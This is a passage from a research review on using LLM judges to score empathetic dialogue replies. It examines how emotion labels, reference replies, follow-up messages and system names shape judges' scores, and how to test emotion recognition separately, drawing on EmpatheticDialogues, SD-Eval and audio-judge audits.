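In *EmoStance*, a study of how to control the emotional stance of a reply, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) treat the recorded reply in EmpatheticDialogues as one plausible continuation rather than the correct one. Their results support this. They rebuilt two earlier systems, CASE and Sibyl, on the same language model as their own system, EmoStance. CASE's replies overlapped more with the recorded ones than Sibyl's (0.135 against 0.112 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences). But when human raters had a preference, they chose EmoStance over CASE in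 80 of 102 cases and Sibyl over EmoStance in 35 of 61. The second result could be chance, and a model judge is more flexible than a count of shared words, but closeness to the reference was evidently a poor guide to which system people liked.

If the judge's prompt includes a reference reply, it should at least state that very different replies can be just as good. Two references that respond to different readings of the message would show this by example.

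### When a system acts on the judge's feedback

A wrong score does more damage if the generator uses it to change its replies. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested this with IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small language models answered the instructions, received feedback from a judge, and then revised their answers, 1,080 in all. A program counted how many constraints the answers satisfied before and after revision.

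| Feedback | Constraints satisfied after one revision |
|---|---|
| None, before revision | 84% |
| From a judge without the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| From a judge with the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

Feedback from the uninformed judge led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When asked to revise without feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The models still had the instructions while revising, so they could recheck their own work, and the judge's complaints mostly hindered them. Over three rounds on a smaller set of answers, the uninformed judge's feedback lowered the share of satisfied constraints from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

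This judge saw none of the task, a harsher condition than most evaluations impose. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request without the checkable constraints, and the share of satisfied constraints still fell by 8 percentage points. A bare request to revise can also make answers worse. On arithmetic problems, it cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's feedback cut it only to 85%.

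Emotional dialogue systems already learn from judges; *EmoLLM*, for example, used a judge model to score candidate replies during training. If a judge that isn't shown the emotion label mistakes the brother's departure for good news, it may recommend a more excited reply. The revised reply would score higher but suit a lonely speaker even less.

One reason for caution about *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* is that its authors work at a company, Hosho. Many of their predictions also failed. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the expected direction. The record of these predictions is in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written. The FRANK results also depend on a small language model that matched the judge's complaints to the labelled errors, and no person checked its matches. The LLM-AggreFact results are more reliable because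 they don't involve that step.

The biggest limitation here is that none of the tasks scored empathy. Each had an external standard for errors, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how warm a reply is. The experiments are good evidence that a judge's input can matter more than the choice of judge, but they don't measure how much an emotion label raises or lowers an empathy score.

### Is an emotion label a source or a reference?

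An emotion label resembles a source because it gives the judge information about the speaker. Speakers in EmpatheticDialogues chose the emotion word themselves, so "lonely" is evidence of how the speaker felt, and the judge can use it to spot a reply that fits the wording of the message but not the feeling behind it. However, a label also resembles a reference, because it limits the judge to one reading of a message that may have several.

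Which resemblance matters more depends on the message. If the speaker writes, "The flat is so quiet now that I leave the radio on all night," the label "lonely" mostly confirms what the words suggest, though it may help a judge that missed the cue. The earlier story about fireworks with a lost friend is harder, because several other labels would fit it as well as the recorded "sentimental". A judge that treats "sentimental" as the only correct label may mark down a reply that gently addresses the speaker's sadness, much as the judge on FRANK rejected true sentences that were missing from the reference.

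For the original message about the brother, the label identifies the emotion the speaker felt, but the generator could not have worked it out, so a low score is poor evidence that the generator lacks skill.

Labels can also be wrong, or too vague to be useful. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave the judge a source that belonged to a different item, it flagged more text overall, and false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The correct source reduced them to 7.5. A judge given a wrong emotion label might likewise find fault with replies that suit the speaker.

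All this is an argument from analogy, because no published experiment appears to have scored the same replies with a correct label, no label and a wrong label in the judge's prompt. Ao and colleagues varied the information they gave the generator but always told the judge the emotion. *Scoring with Large Language Models* (2024) studied how models score empathy in dialogues. It used a dataset that records emotion and sentiment, but left how to use them in scoring to future work.

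The closest human parallel is an experiment in *Soda-Eval* (2024). Raters first scored a reply after seeing only the dialogue, then could change their scores after seeing a list of problems that GPT-4 had found. Their ratings moved towards the model's, though some raters moved much more than others. They may have recognised real problems that they had missed, or they may simply have deferred to the list. Both explanations are also possible when a model judge changes its scores after receiving a label.

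A direct test would need some messages that make the emotion clear and some that leave it open. For each message, the judge would score a reply that suits the recorded emotion, one that suits a different emotion, and one that assumes no particular emotion, under all three label conditions. If the message is ambiguous, the score for "Congratulations" could reasonably rise when the label changes from "lonely" to "content". But if the speaker has described crying every evening, the same rise would mean that the judge is following the label and ignoring the message. If adding a correct label lowers the score of the reply that assumes no particular emotion, the judge is probably treating the label as an answer that the reply should have contained.

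Until someone runs such a test, anyone who includes the label in a prompt should explain where the label came from and how to use it. For example, they could explain that the speaker chose "sentimental" from a list, and that a reply may respond to any feeling consistent with both that word and the conversation.

### A judge without the label still guesses

Leaving out the emotion label does not make the judge neutral. To decide whether "Congratulations" is appropriate, the judge has to infer what the speaker feels, and it can then use that inference much as it would use a label.

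Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found signs of this on factual questions. Given no background knowledge, their judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and compare the given answer with it, but this is not certain because the two prompts were also worded differently. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested this process by having judges answer a question first and then use their own answer as a reference. Judges got better at spotting errors when their own answer was right, but their verdicts got worse when it was wrong, because they penalised correct answers.

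A judge's own beliefs can interfere even when the prompt supplies the answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines such failures in question answering, where the judge must check an answer against a given reference. So a researcher who puts the label "lonely" in the prompt can't assume it will override the judge's own reading of the speaker as pleased.

A judge's wrong guess about the emotion does the most harm when the generator has made the same guess, because the judge then approves the mistake. Using a judge from another company may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three language model judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.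 That figure measures overlap between judges, and the overlap between a generator and a judge might be higher or lower.

The judge could write down the speaker's likely emotion before it scores the reply. This would let a researcher see the guess, but it may also commit the judge to it. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had a judge that could not see the source first reconstruct what the source probably said, the share of errors it found fell from 83% to 65%, perhaps because it relied on its reconstruction. It might work better to ask the judge for every feeling the message reasonably allows, with the words that support each one. A judge that lists both relief and loneliness would have a reason to question the congratulations, though this too is untested.

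### The speaker's next message

The speaker's next message can clarify what the original message left unclear. If the speaker answers "Congratulations" with "Actually, I'm dreading the evenings," the reply clearly missed their mood. Users' reactions can also help improve a reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models did consistently better with a user's feedback than without it.

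Yet a judge that sees the speaker's next message is scoring with hindsight. Two speakers could write the same thing and receive the same reply, and one could answer "Thanks, I can't wait to paint his room" while the other says she is dreading the evenings. If the judge gives the first exchange a 5 and the second a 1, it has measured the outcome, which is worth knowing, but the generator produced the same reply from the same evidence both times.

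The prompt for *EmoLLM*'s judge contains the scenario, the recent turns, the reply and the "user follow-up". In a single answer, the judge assesses whether the conversation has reached a satisfactory emotional resolution, scores the reply's empathic appropriateness and assesses whether the reply is factually reliable. The follow-up is clearly relevant to judging resolution, but it could also lead the judge to give a clumsy reply a higher appropriateness score because the user reacted well.

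The follow-up also comes from a language model playing the user, so it is a prediction of how a person might react. Such simulations can be too forgiving. *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of simulated patients for nursing students to practise with, cites evaluations in which simulated patients were overly agreeable and did not always react appropriately to poor communication. If the simulated user thanks the generator for a bad reply, the judge receives false evidence that the reply worked.

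It is unknown how much the follow-up affected *EmoLLM*'s scores. In a small manual check, raters ranked whole conversations from three systems without knowing which system produced each one, and *EmoLLM* ranked best on average. This doesn't settle the question, because the conversations included the simulated user's reactions.

Real users' reactions are hard to interpret as well. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy signal for training models. One user in its data combined praise and a complaint in one message, writing "Good answer" and then asking the model to continue from step 17. Such messages were rare (5 of 443 user turns), but users may also thank a chatbot out of habit or change the subject because its reply hurt them.

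The safest arrangement is for the judge to score appropriateness without seeing the message that follows the reply, and to score the outcome in a separate call that includes it. Scoring appropriateness again with that message included would show how much hindsight changes the score.

### System names and experimental conditions

The judge should not see the name of the system that wrote a reply. The name is not evidence of whether the reply suits the speaker, but it can affect the score if the judge associates it with good or bad work, or if the prompt calls one system "ours" and another "baseline".

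Cai and colleagues left the names of methods and models out of the prompts for their four judge models, and the nursing experts also compared systems in anonymous pairs. The judge models did receive each system's record of the patient's emotions and its explanations for any changes. The judge models needed the explanations because one criterion was the quality of the reasoning, but a distinctive style or length could still reveal which system it was. The emotion record comes from the system under test, so it can't be treated as a gold label. A simulated patient's words may match the recorded fear even if fear makes no sense in the situation. To address this, Cai and colleagues scored the plausibility of the emotional change separately.

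Small details can undo the anonymity. The judges' input in that study included a sample identifier, which is harmless if it is a random code but would reveal the condition if it were something like "baseline-017".

Jin and colleagues took similar care with their 20 human raters, who made 800 comparisons. The researchers hid the system names, the emoji annotations used to train their system, and the signals that controlled each reply's emotional stance. A rater who knew a reply was supposed to sound encouraging might look for encouragement and find it. The same precaution makes sense for a model judge.

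The judge should not be told whether the generator had the emotion label, even though telling it may seem fairer. A judge that knows the label was hidden might raise the score of "Congratulations" from 2 to 6 to allow for the missing information. The score would then no longer measure how well the reply suits the speaker, and the allowance could vary from one reply to the next. It is better to record the condition separately and account for it when comparing scores. Some replies will still reveal the condition, for instance by naming a feeling that the message never mentions.

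Researchers can test whether naming a reply's source changes the judge's scores. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice labelled "Human" or "LLM", and the label varied independently of who had written the advice. A model judge can be tested the same way by having it score each reply with the name of the system that wrote it, with another system's name, and with no name. The text of the reply stays the same, so any difference in score larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the name.

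## What changes when the generator does not see the emotion label

Rashkin and colleagues withheld the gold emotion label from the models they tested, and later researchers mostly did the same. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) trained its models with the labels but hid them during testing to "evaluate the empathetic ability of all the models". The system in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) replies from the conversation alone, without the label or the speaker's written description of the situation.

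Hiding the emotion label imitates normal conversation and tests whether the generator can work out what a person feels, which is part of empathy. When the label is visible, the generator can simply repeat it, which may make the reply look more perceptive than it is.

All of this assumes that the generator could infer the emotion from its input. If it could not, a reply that fits the hidden label does so by luck.

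### Messages that do not reveal their labels

Some messages in EmpatheticDialogues give almost no clue to the recorded emotion. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied how a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, processes the dataset's emotions, and gave it only the speaker's first message to answer. One of these messages, "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday," is labeled "grateful". Another, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday," is labeled "furious".

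Presumably someone helped the stranded driver and something happened to the cake. The label describes the whole situation, but the speaker may not reach the important part until a later message. Bollepally and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation of their study. Longer conversations help, but test items are often short. In the version of the dataset that *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* used, the generator received about two messages on average.

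A single label also cannot show how feelings change during a dialogue. *Building a Dialogue Corpus Annotated with Expressed and Experienced Emotions* (2022) points out that EmpatheticDialogues is unsuitable for studying how emotions shift from one message to the next because it labels each dialogue as a whole. The driver, for example, may have been frightened at first, then annoyed, and grateful only once help arrived.

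If the generator answers the first message with "Oh no, that sounds stressful," most people would find the reply sensible, but a judge that sees the label "grateful" may mark it down for missing the emotion. "I hope someone kind stopped to help!" would probably score higher, even though the message doesn't support it any better.

### The highest score without the label

A generator that does not see the emotion label can score lower than one that does, even if it makes the best possible use of the message. This gap results from how the scores are averaged.

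Let x be everything the blind generator receives, e the speaker's emotion, r a reply, and s(r, e) the judge's score for that reply when the emotion is e. The blind generator has to choose one reply to x without knowing e. The average score of that reply, weighting each emotion by its probability given x, is E[s(r, e) | x]. The best blind generator chooses the reply with the highest average. An informed generator can choose the best reply for each emotion separately, so its average can be higher:

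max over r of E[s(r, e) | x] ≤ E[max over r of s(r, e) | x]

No reply can score higher for an emotion than the best reply for that emotion. A reply's average score across emotions therefore cannot exceed the average of those best scores, even if it is the reply the best blind generator chooses. The two averages are equal only if a single reply is best, or tied for best, for every emotion the message allows.

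For the message about the brother, suppose that 60% of the people who would write it are lonely and 40% are relieved. A judge that knows the emotion scores three replies from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Speaker is lonely (60%) | Speaker is relieved (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling: "The evenings must be quiet without him." | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Congratulating: "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!" | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
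| Open: "Is it lonely without him, or are you glad of the space?" | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The consoling reply, for example, averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. If these are the only options, a blind generator does best by asking the open question every time, which averages 4.0. An informed generator consoles the lonely speakers and congratulates the relieved ones, which averages 5. The blind generator scores one point lower even though it chose the best reply available without the label. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information.

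The example also separates the effect of missing information from that of poor judgement. A blind generator that always congratulates averages 2.6, which is 2.4 points below the informed one. The hidden label accounts for 1.0 of those points, and the generator's choice of reply accounts for the other 1.4.

A clearer message narrows the gap. If the speaker mentions leaving the radio on all night because the flat is so quiet, the chance of loneliness might be 90%. Consoling then scores 4.7 on average, only 0.3 points less than the generator would score if it saw the label. With the scores in the table, the generator should congratulate when the chance of loneliness is below 25%, ask the open question when it is between 25% and 67%, and console when it is higher.

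The size of the gap depends on the rubric as much as on the message. In the sample prompt given earlier, the open question scored a 5 because it leaves room for either feeling. If a judge with the label also gave it a 5, the blind generator could reach that score and the gap would disappear. If the judge gave it a 3 for failing to commit to a feeling, consoling would become the blind generator's best choice and the gap would grow to 1.2 points.

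These scores may reward vagueness. A judge might also give "That's a big change!" a 4, whichever emotion is in the judge's prompt, because nothing in the reply is wrong. The open question reflects two specific feelings, while the vague reply would suit almost any news. If both average 4.0, a developer who selects replies by score has no reason to prefer the question.

A test with only one reply also leaves out the speaker's answer, which is the main benefit of asking. If the speaker says, "Honestly, I hate it," the generator can write a consoling reply that scores 5, raising its average over the two replies to 4.5.

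Comparing the scores of blind and informed systems can be misleading. An informed generator that averages 4.3 would rank above the blind one at 4.0, even though only the informed one could have done better. The same problem arises across papers, because some systems reply from the conversation alone, while others, such as Qi's, also receive the speaker's description of the situation. A higher score for the second kind may be due to the extra input.

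The probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also depend on how researchers built the dataset. Rashkin and colleagues kept the numbers for each emotion roughly even, so gratitude is about as common in EmpatheticDialogues as sadness. A message about a broken-down car probably comes from an annoyed person more often in ordinary life than in the dataset. A generator that expected emotions to be as common as they are in ordinary life would therefore score lower.

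### How often readers recover the label

The size of the problem depends on how many labels a careful reader could infer. No published study appears to have measured how often people can name the recorded emotion from the messages in EmpatheticDialogues, but several have measured this for models.

In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) had ChatGPT infer the speaker's emotion before replying. In *Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the dataset and checked where the recorded emotion label ranked among its guesses.

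Bollepally and colleagues studied Llama's internal activations using 10 of the 32 emotion labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, on the situation descriptions. For first messages, they instead checked which emotion's typical activation pattern each message's activations most resembled.

| Study | Text | Possible labels | Recorded label ranked first |
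|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, ChatGPT | Conversation | 32 | 39.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, small trained model | Conversation | 32 | 42.0% |
| Bollepally and colleagues, probe | Situation description | 10 | 63.6% |
| Bollepally and colleagues, closest pattern | First message | 10 | 50.5% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the idea that first messages reveal less than descriptions, but the change of method could also explain it. A classifier that used only word frequencies got 54.6% on the descriptions, so individual words carry much of the evidence there.

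The other labels may still be recoverable, since many errors are near misses. The small model of Yang and colleagues had the recorded label among its first three guesses 66% of the time and among its first ten 87% of the time. The labels also overlap heavily. Rashkin and colleagues listed the three most-used content words for each emotion, and "afraid" and "terrified" share the same three ("scared", "night" and "I'm"). "Guilty" and "ashamed" also share all three of theirs. A probe that Bollepally and colleagues trained to tell "afraid" from "terrified" was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For "lonely" and "furious", it was right 99% of the time.

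Accuracy at identifying emotions is a poor measure of how many replies get worse when the label is hidden, because it counts all errors equally. Confusing "afraid" with "terrified" hardly affects a reply, since the same words of comfort would suit both, but confusing "lonely" with "relieved" matters a great deal.

Accuracy also varies from label to label. *The Emotional Spectrum of LLMs* (2024) reports that a language model trained on the dataset recognised 68% of conversations labelled "annoyed" but only 27% of those labelled "angry" and 24% of those labelled "afraid". The model sometimes answered with a word outside the list of 32, and the researchers discarded those answers as outliers. This rule would exclude an answer such as "relieved" even when it described the speaker well.

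Predicting the emotion labels depends partly on knowing the dataset. A small trained model slightly outperformed ChatGPT, perhaps because it had seen thousands of examples of what workers called "sentimental" or "prepared". In their 2025 study of empathy tasks, Lahnala and colleagues class predicting these labels as "empathy-adjacent", meaning related to empathy but not a measure of it.

Today's strongest models may well do better than a 2023 chatbot and a few small models. But if 60% of the people who write a message are lonely and 40% are relieved, no one who reads only that message can identify the emotion correctly more than 60% of the time. The published figures cannot show how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from ambiguity in the messages.

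Human relabeling of other datasets suggests that the messages account for a good part of it. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people relabeled samples of two television dialogue datasets, MELD and EmoryNLP, choosing one emotion per turn from the original lists. According to the paper, the results call into question treating a single label as the truth.

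*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that customers in simulated service chats reported with those that three outsiders inferred from their messages. When customers reported relief, the outsiders were more likely to choose gratitude or joy. Customers sometimes reported that no label on the list fitted, which the outsiders never did. Outsiders can evidently be confident about a feeling that the speaker would describe differently or could not find on the list.

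When a generator cannot see the emotion label, its best reply depends on how likely each possible emotion is, not only on which is most likely. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared people's judgements of the emotions in a text with those of models including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. As its title indicates, the models were better at identifying the labels than at reflecting people's uncertainty about them. In the example of the flat, a generator that treats a 60% chance of loneliness as a certainty will console every speaker and score an average of 3.8 instead of 4.0.

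### What the label was worth in spoken dialogue

SD-Eval, a 2024 benchmark of spoken utterances by Ao and colleagues, provides the fullest measurement of how an emotion label affects replies. Its emotion test has 1,289 utterances by speakers who sound sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or happy. The researchers trained versions of the same language model on different inputs, including labels predicted by a program that recognises emotion in the voice. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 1 to 10.

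| Generator's input | No label | Predicted label | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcript | 4.47 | 6.13 | 6.47 |
| Exact transcript | Not tested | 6.38 | 6.74 |
| Recording | 5.30 | 6.11 | 6.41 |

With automatic transcripts, the gold label added 2.00 points and the predicted label added 1.66, or 83% as much. Most of the gold label's gain could therefore be recovered from the speaker's voice.

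The generator with the recording had the same voice input as the program, but its score still rose from 5.30 to 6.11 when it also received the program's prediction. That part of the shortfall is a real weakness in the generator, because it had not made full use of the recording.

The gains would not be this large in ordinary conversation, because the label was unusually valuable in this test set. Ao and colleagues excluded utterances whose words matched the voice in sentiment, and a generator with only the transcript would have handled many of those well. They also left out neutral and surprised speech.

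The table also doesn't show what happens when one fixed model receives a label, because each score belongs to a separately trained generator. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the training replies with the speaker's emotion in its prompt, so the generators without labels learned from replies that depended on information missing from their input. This may have taught them to write bland replies that average across emotions.

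GPT-4o also wrote the benchmark's reference replies, five for each test utterance, again knowing the emotion. These references affected BLEU and similar scores but not GPT-4o's ratings, because the judging prompt in the appendix contained only the speaker's words, the emotion and the reply. GPT-4o might still give higher ratings to a familiar style, but among the generators that had automatic transcripts, three judge models from other developers also scored the one without a label lowest and the one with the gold label highest. The size of the effect varied between judges, with the gold label adding 1.29 points to Yi-1.5's ratings and 3.69 to Gemma's.

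Human ratings of a sample of 50 emotional utterances followed the same pattern, averaging 5.05 for the generator with the automatic transcript, 6.31 for the one with the recording and 7.29 for the one with the exact transcript and gold label. Across individual replies, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings (0.57 on Kendall's tau, a stricter measure). The best of the older metrics, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the reply and the reference, reached 0.38.

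A correlation of 0.73 is high for this kind of task, but it pools replies from three generators of very different quality. A judge can reach a high correlation partly by telling the generators apart, even if it does not correctly rank replies from the same generator. Ao and colleagues do not say whether the human raters saw the emotion label. If they did, they and GPT-4o were checking replies against the same label.

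### Labels that add little information

In SD-Eval, the emotion label gave the generator information that was missing from the words. When a label only repeats what the words already imply, any benefit must come from emphasizing the emotion.

Rashkin and colleagues tested the effect of an emotion label by putting a predicted emotion word in front of the text. Their classifier predicted the word from the text itself, so it added no new information. For systems that picked replies from a collection, human empathy ratings rose from 3.71 to 3.93 with a large language model (BERT) but fell from 3.76 to 3.44 with a smaller one. For the system that composed its replies, ratings fell from 3.25 to 3.16. Adding a predicted topic instead of an emotion raised the BERT system's rating more, to 4.03, so the benefit was not specific to emotion.

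Later results look more favorable to emphasizing emotion. Qian and colleagues had ChatGPT infer the speaker's emotion and situation before writing its reply. Human raters found these replies more empathetic than ChatGPT's usual ones in 59% of comparisons and less empathetic in 17%. The raters preferred the new replies even more often for informativeness, so extra detail may account for some of the difference in empathy ratings.

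The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's guess at the emotion with the gold label. This made the replies slightly more similar to the recorded ones, raising the BLEU score from 4.99 to 5.49. But ChatGPT's usual replies had scored 6.19, and people liked them less than the replies based on its guess. Nobody rated the replies written with the gold label, so it is unknown whether the label improved them.

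*The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Uzun, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, did collect human ratings. Uzun adapted 24 situations from EmpatheticDialogues and wrote two versions of each, one that only implied the emotion and one that added a sentence such as "I feel really lonely." Two small language models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, answered both versions without any instruction to be empathetic, producing 96 replies. Sixteen people each rated 24 replies on two scales from 0 to 10, so every reply had four raters.

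| Model | Type of empathy | Emotion implied | Emotion stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Cognitive | 5.45 | 6.31 |
| OLMo-2 | Affective | 4.17 | 5.38 |
| OLMo-3 | Cognitive | 6.38 | 7.31 |
| OLMo-3 | Affective | 6.26 | 7.22 |

Stating the emotion raised every average by about one point. Most of the situations already made the feeling fairly clear. One speaker broke a vase at their mother's house and hid it, and the added sentence was "I feel really guilty." In cases like this, missing information is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

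The models may have written better replies because the added sentence drew attention to the feeling, or they may have seemed more understanding because they repeated the emotion word. The exact word appeared in 23 of the 48 replies to the explicit versions and 5 of the 48 replies to the implicit ones. However, this count is a poor measure of whether the models recognised the emotion. When a speaker described caring for an ageing mother and having no friends, OLMo-3 wrote that it was understandable to feel "isolated", which Uzun's count would not treat as a match for "lonely".

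The added sentence may also have changed how raters judged the replies, because they saw the same version of the situation as the model. A rater who has just read "I feel really lonely" may rate a reply about loneliness higher than a rater who has to guess the feeling. The design therefore cannot separate the sentence's effect on the replies from its effect on the raters. Showing raters the same reply with each version of the situation would help to separate the two.

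The raters also disagreed considerably, especially about cognitive empathy, which depends most on identifying the emotion. Across the four groups of raters, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 for cognitive empathy and from 0.48 to 0.78 for affective empathy, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. The overall rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it was statistically significant and appeared for both models and both types of empathy.

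A few situations were more ambiguous, such as the story about fireworks with a former best friend. Uzun counted it among the 12 positive situations, although many readers would call it sad. In such cases the added sentence does give the model new information. A larger study could compare the gain for ambiguous and obvious situations.

### Responding to an emotion without copying it

A judge that has the label can also wrongly penalize a reply for not expressing the speaker's emotion, though a furious speaker, for example, rarely needs a furious reply. In another of Uzun's situations, a speaker whose car hasn't started for months is jealous of a friend's new one, and a jealous reply would make no sense.

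Bollepally and colleagues measured how much of the speaker's emotion carried over into Llama's replies. For each of ten emotions, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes that emotion from the average of all ten. They then scored how closely each message and reply matched the direction for the speaker's emotion, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average score fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, and the reply scored lower than the message in 77% of the 200 pairs.

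The drop was largest for furious and angry speakers, while replies to grateful speakers matched the emotion more closely than the speakers' own messages had. Of the ten emotions, the speaker's was the closest match for 85% of replies to grateful speakers, 10% of replies to furious speakers and none of the replies to devastated speakers.

Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge that a calm reply to fear or anger may be what a supportive listener should give, so these results should not be read as a list of failures. The calm may also come from a trained preference for positive language, or from the prompt, which cast the model as a medical assistant. No one rated the replies, so the measurements cannot distinguish appropriately calm replies from merely cheerful ones.

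People don't simply copy the speaker's emotion either. In EmpatheticDialogues, "nervous" is among the three words that anxious speakers used most, while their listeners' top three include "good" and "hope". When speakers were sad or devastated, listeners' most common words included "sorry". When speakers were frightened, listeners often said "scary", which acknowledges the fear without claiming to share it. *Building a Dialogue Corpus Annotated with Expressed and Experienced Emotions* records the emotion that a message expresses separately from the emotion that it produces in the listener.

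Rubrics are often unclear about whether a reply's sentiment should suit the user's emotion or match it. Ao and colleagues asked their judge to consider whether the reply contained "an appropriate sentiment with respect to the user's emotion", which could mean either. It is safer to state in the prompt that a reply should respond to the speaker's feeling but need not share it.

The distinction matters even more when the generator cannot see the emotion label, because an open question can suit both a lonely and a relieved speaker even though it cannot express both emotions. Suppose a judge scores replies on whether their emotion matches the speaker's, and gives the question about the brother a 2 in either case. The generator's best strategy is then to console everyone, for an average score of 3.8. This means assuming that every speaker is lonely, including the 40% who are glad to have the flat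 to themselves.

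## How to test emotion recognition and response quality separately

A generator that consoles everyone can get a decent average score without recognising anyone's emotion. To test recognition, researchers need to change only the emotion. That is difficult in text, where a different emotion usually means different words, but easy in speech. Someone can say "My brother finally moved out of the flat we shared" with a laugh or in a tired monotone, and the transcript is identical.

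### Same words, two tones

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) used this property of speech to test judges. Audio-language models accept recordings as well as text, and developers increasingly use them to judge voice assistants. But these judges may base their verdicts on the words and ignore paralinguistic evidence such as tone, pitch and timing.

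In a counterfactual audit, each item consists of one sentence, two recordings of it in contrasting emotions, and two replies, each written to suit one of the recordings without naming the emotion. The judge gets one recording at a time and chooses the more appropriate reply, so the correct choice changes with the recording. A judge that ignores tone will choose the same reply both times and be right half the time.

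The main version has 189 sentences, which give 378 choices, with contrasts such as anger versus sadness. In a second format, the judge gets both recordings and both replies and has to match them. Miller and colleagues call the two formats pointwise and pairwise, although the judge compares two replies in both. The judges were instructed to focus only on tone of voice. Chance is 50% for every row of this table.

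| Task | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match both recordings to both replies | 91.0% | 86.0% | 55.9% |
| Choose a reply for one recording | 65.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Choose between two emotions for one recording | 76.5% | 82.0% | 59.0% |
| Choose a reply when the emotion is given in text | 96.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Choose a reply when the judge's own guess at the emotion is given in text | 74.3% | 78.4% | 56.1% |

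Gemini-3-Pro was right 91.0% of the time when it matched both recordings but only 65.3% when it judged one, as is usual in an evaluation. Without the instruction about tone, it was right 84.3% and 55.2% of the time, respectively. Under a standard statistical model of such choices, the extra evidence from a second recording would by itself raise 65% to only about 71%.

A preference for one of the replies could explain some of the rest. A judge that favors one reply regardless of tone will choose it for both recordings and get one wrong. When the task is matching, the judge has to give each recording a different reply, so that preference can't determine the answer. Miller and colleagues used another model to check that paired replies were of similar quality. The average differences were between 0.4 and 0.7 points on five-point scales, so a judge could still favor one reply in individual pairs.

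### Why a judge chooses the wrong reply

A wrong choice doesn't show whether the judge misread the tone or didn't know which reply would suit it. Miller and colleagues therefore tested each item with three probes. The emotion probe asks the judge which of two emotions the recording conveys. The reply probe gives it the transcript and the correct emotion in text, and asks it to choose a reply. The third probe is the original task of choosing a reply from the recording alone. The combination of results suggests a cause:

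| Emotion probe | Reply probe | If the choice from audio is wrong | If the choice from audio is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The judge has both skills but failed to combine them | The judge is working as intended |
| Failed | Passed | The judge misread the tone | It was right without identifying the emotion |
| Passed | Failed | The judge can't tell which reply suits the emotion | It was right without that skill |
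| Failed | Failed | The judge lacks both skills | It was right by accident |

GPT-4o failed mostly at the emotion probe, where it scored 59.0%, not far above chance. Gemini-3-Pro did better on both component probes, but it still chose the wrong reply from audio on 26% of the single-turn items where it passed both probes. Those failures were 19% of all items.

Some of the 26% is probably due to luck on the emotion probe, since a judge that can't recognise the emotion will still pass half the time. If Gemini-3-Pro either recognised an emotion or guessed, its 76.5% would be about 53% recognised and 23.5% guessed correctly. If it then guessed again on the guessed items when choosing a reply, its failure rate would be about 15% even if it had no difficulty combining the skills.

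The last row of the earlier table is better evidence of such a difficulty. When Miller and colleagues gave each judge the transcript and its own guess at the emotion, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.3% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose from 60.1% to 78.4%. The guesses contained only what the judges had already extracted from the recordings. But the replies were also in text instead of audio, which may account for some of the improvement.

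The audit also has a harder version, with 500 pairs of whole conversations. The user says the same words in both conversations of a pair but becomes frustrated at a different point. In one example, an assistant can't find a cheap seafood restaurant and later gives conflicting information about how clean a guesthouse's bathrooms are. If the user sounds frazzled right after the restaurant search, the final reply should address that failure. If the user stays cheerful until the answer about the bathrooms, the reply should apologise for the conflicting information instead.

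No judge scored above 54.5% when judging one conversation at a time. Even when Gemini-3-Pro was given the correct emotion for every turn as text, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, so misreading the tone explained only some of its errors. It also had trouble working out what had upset the user.

### How well people did

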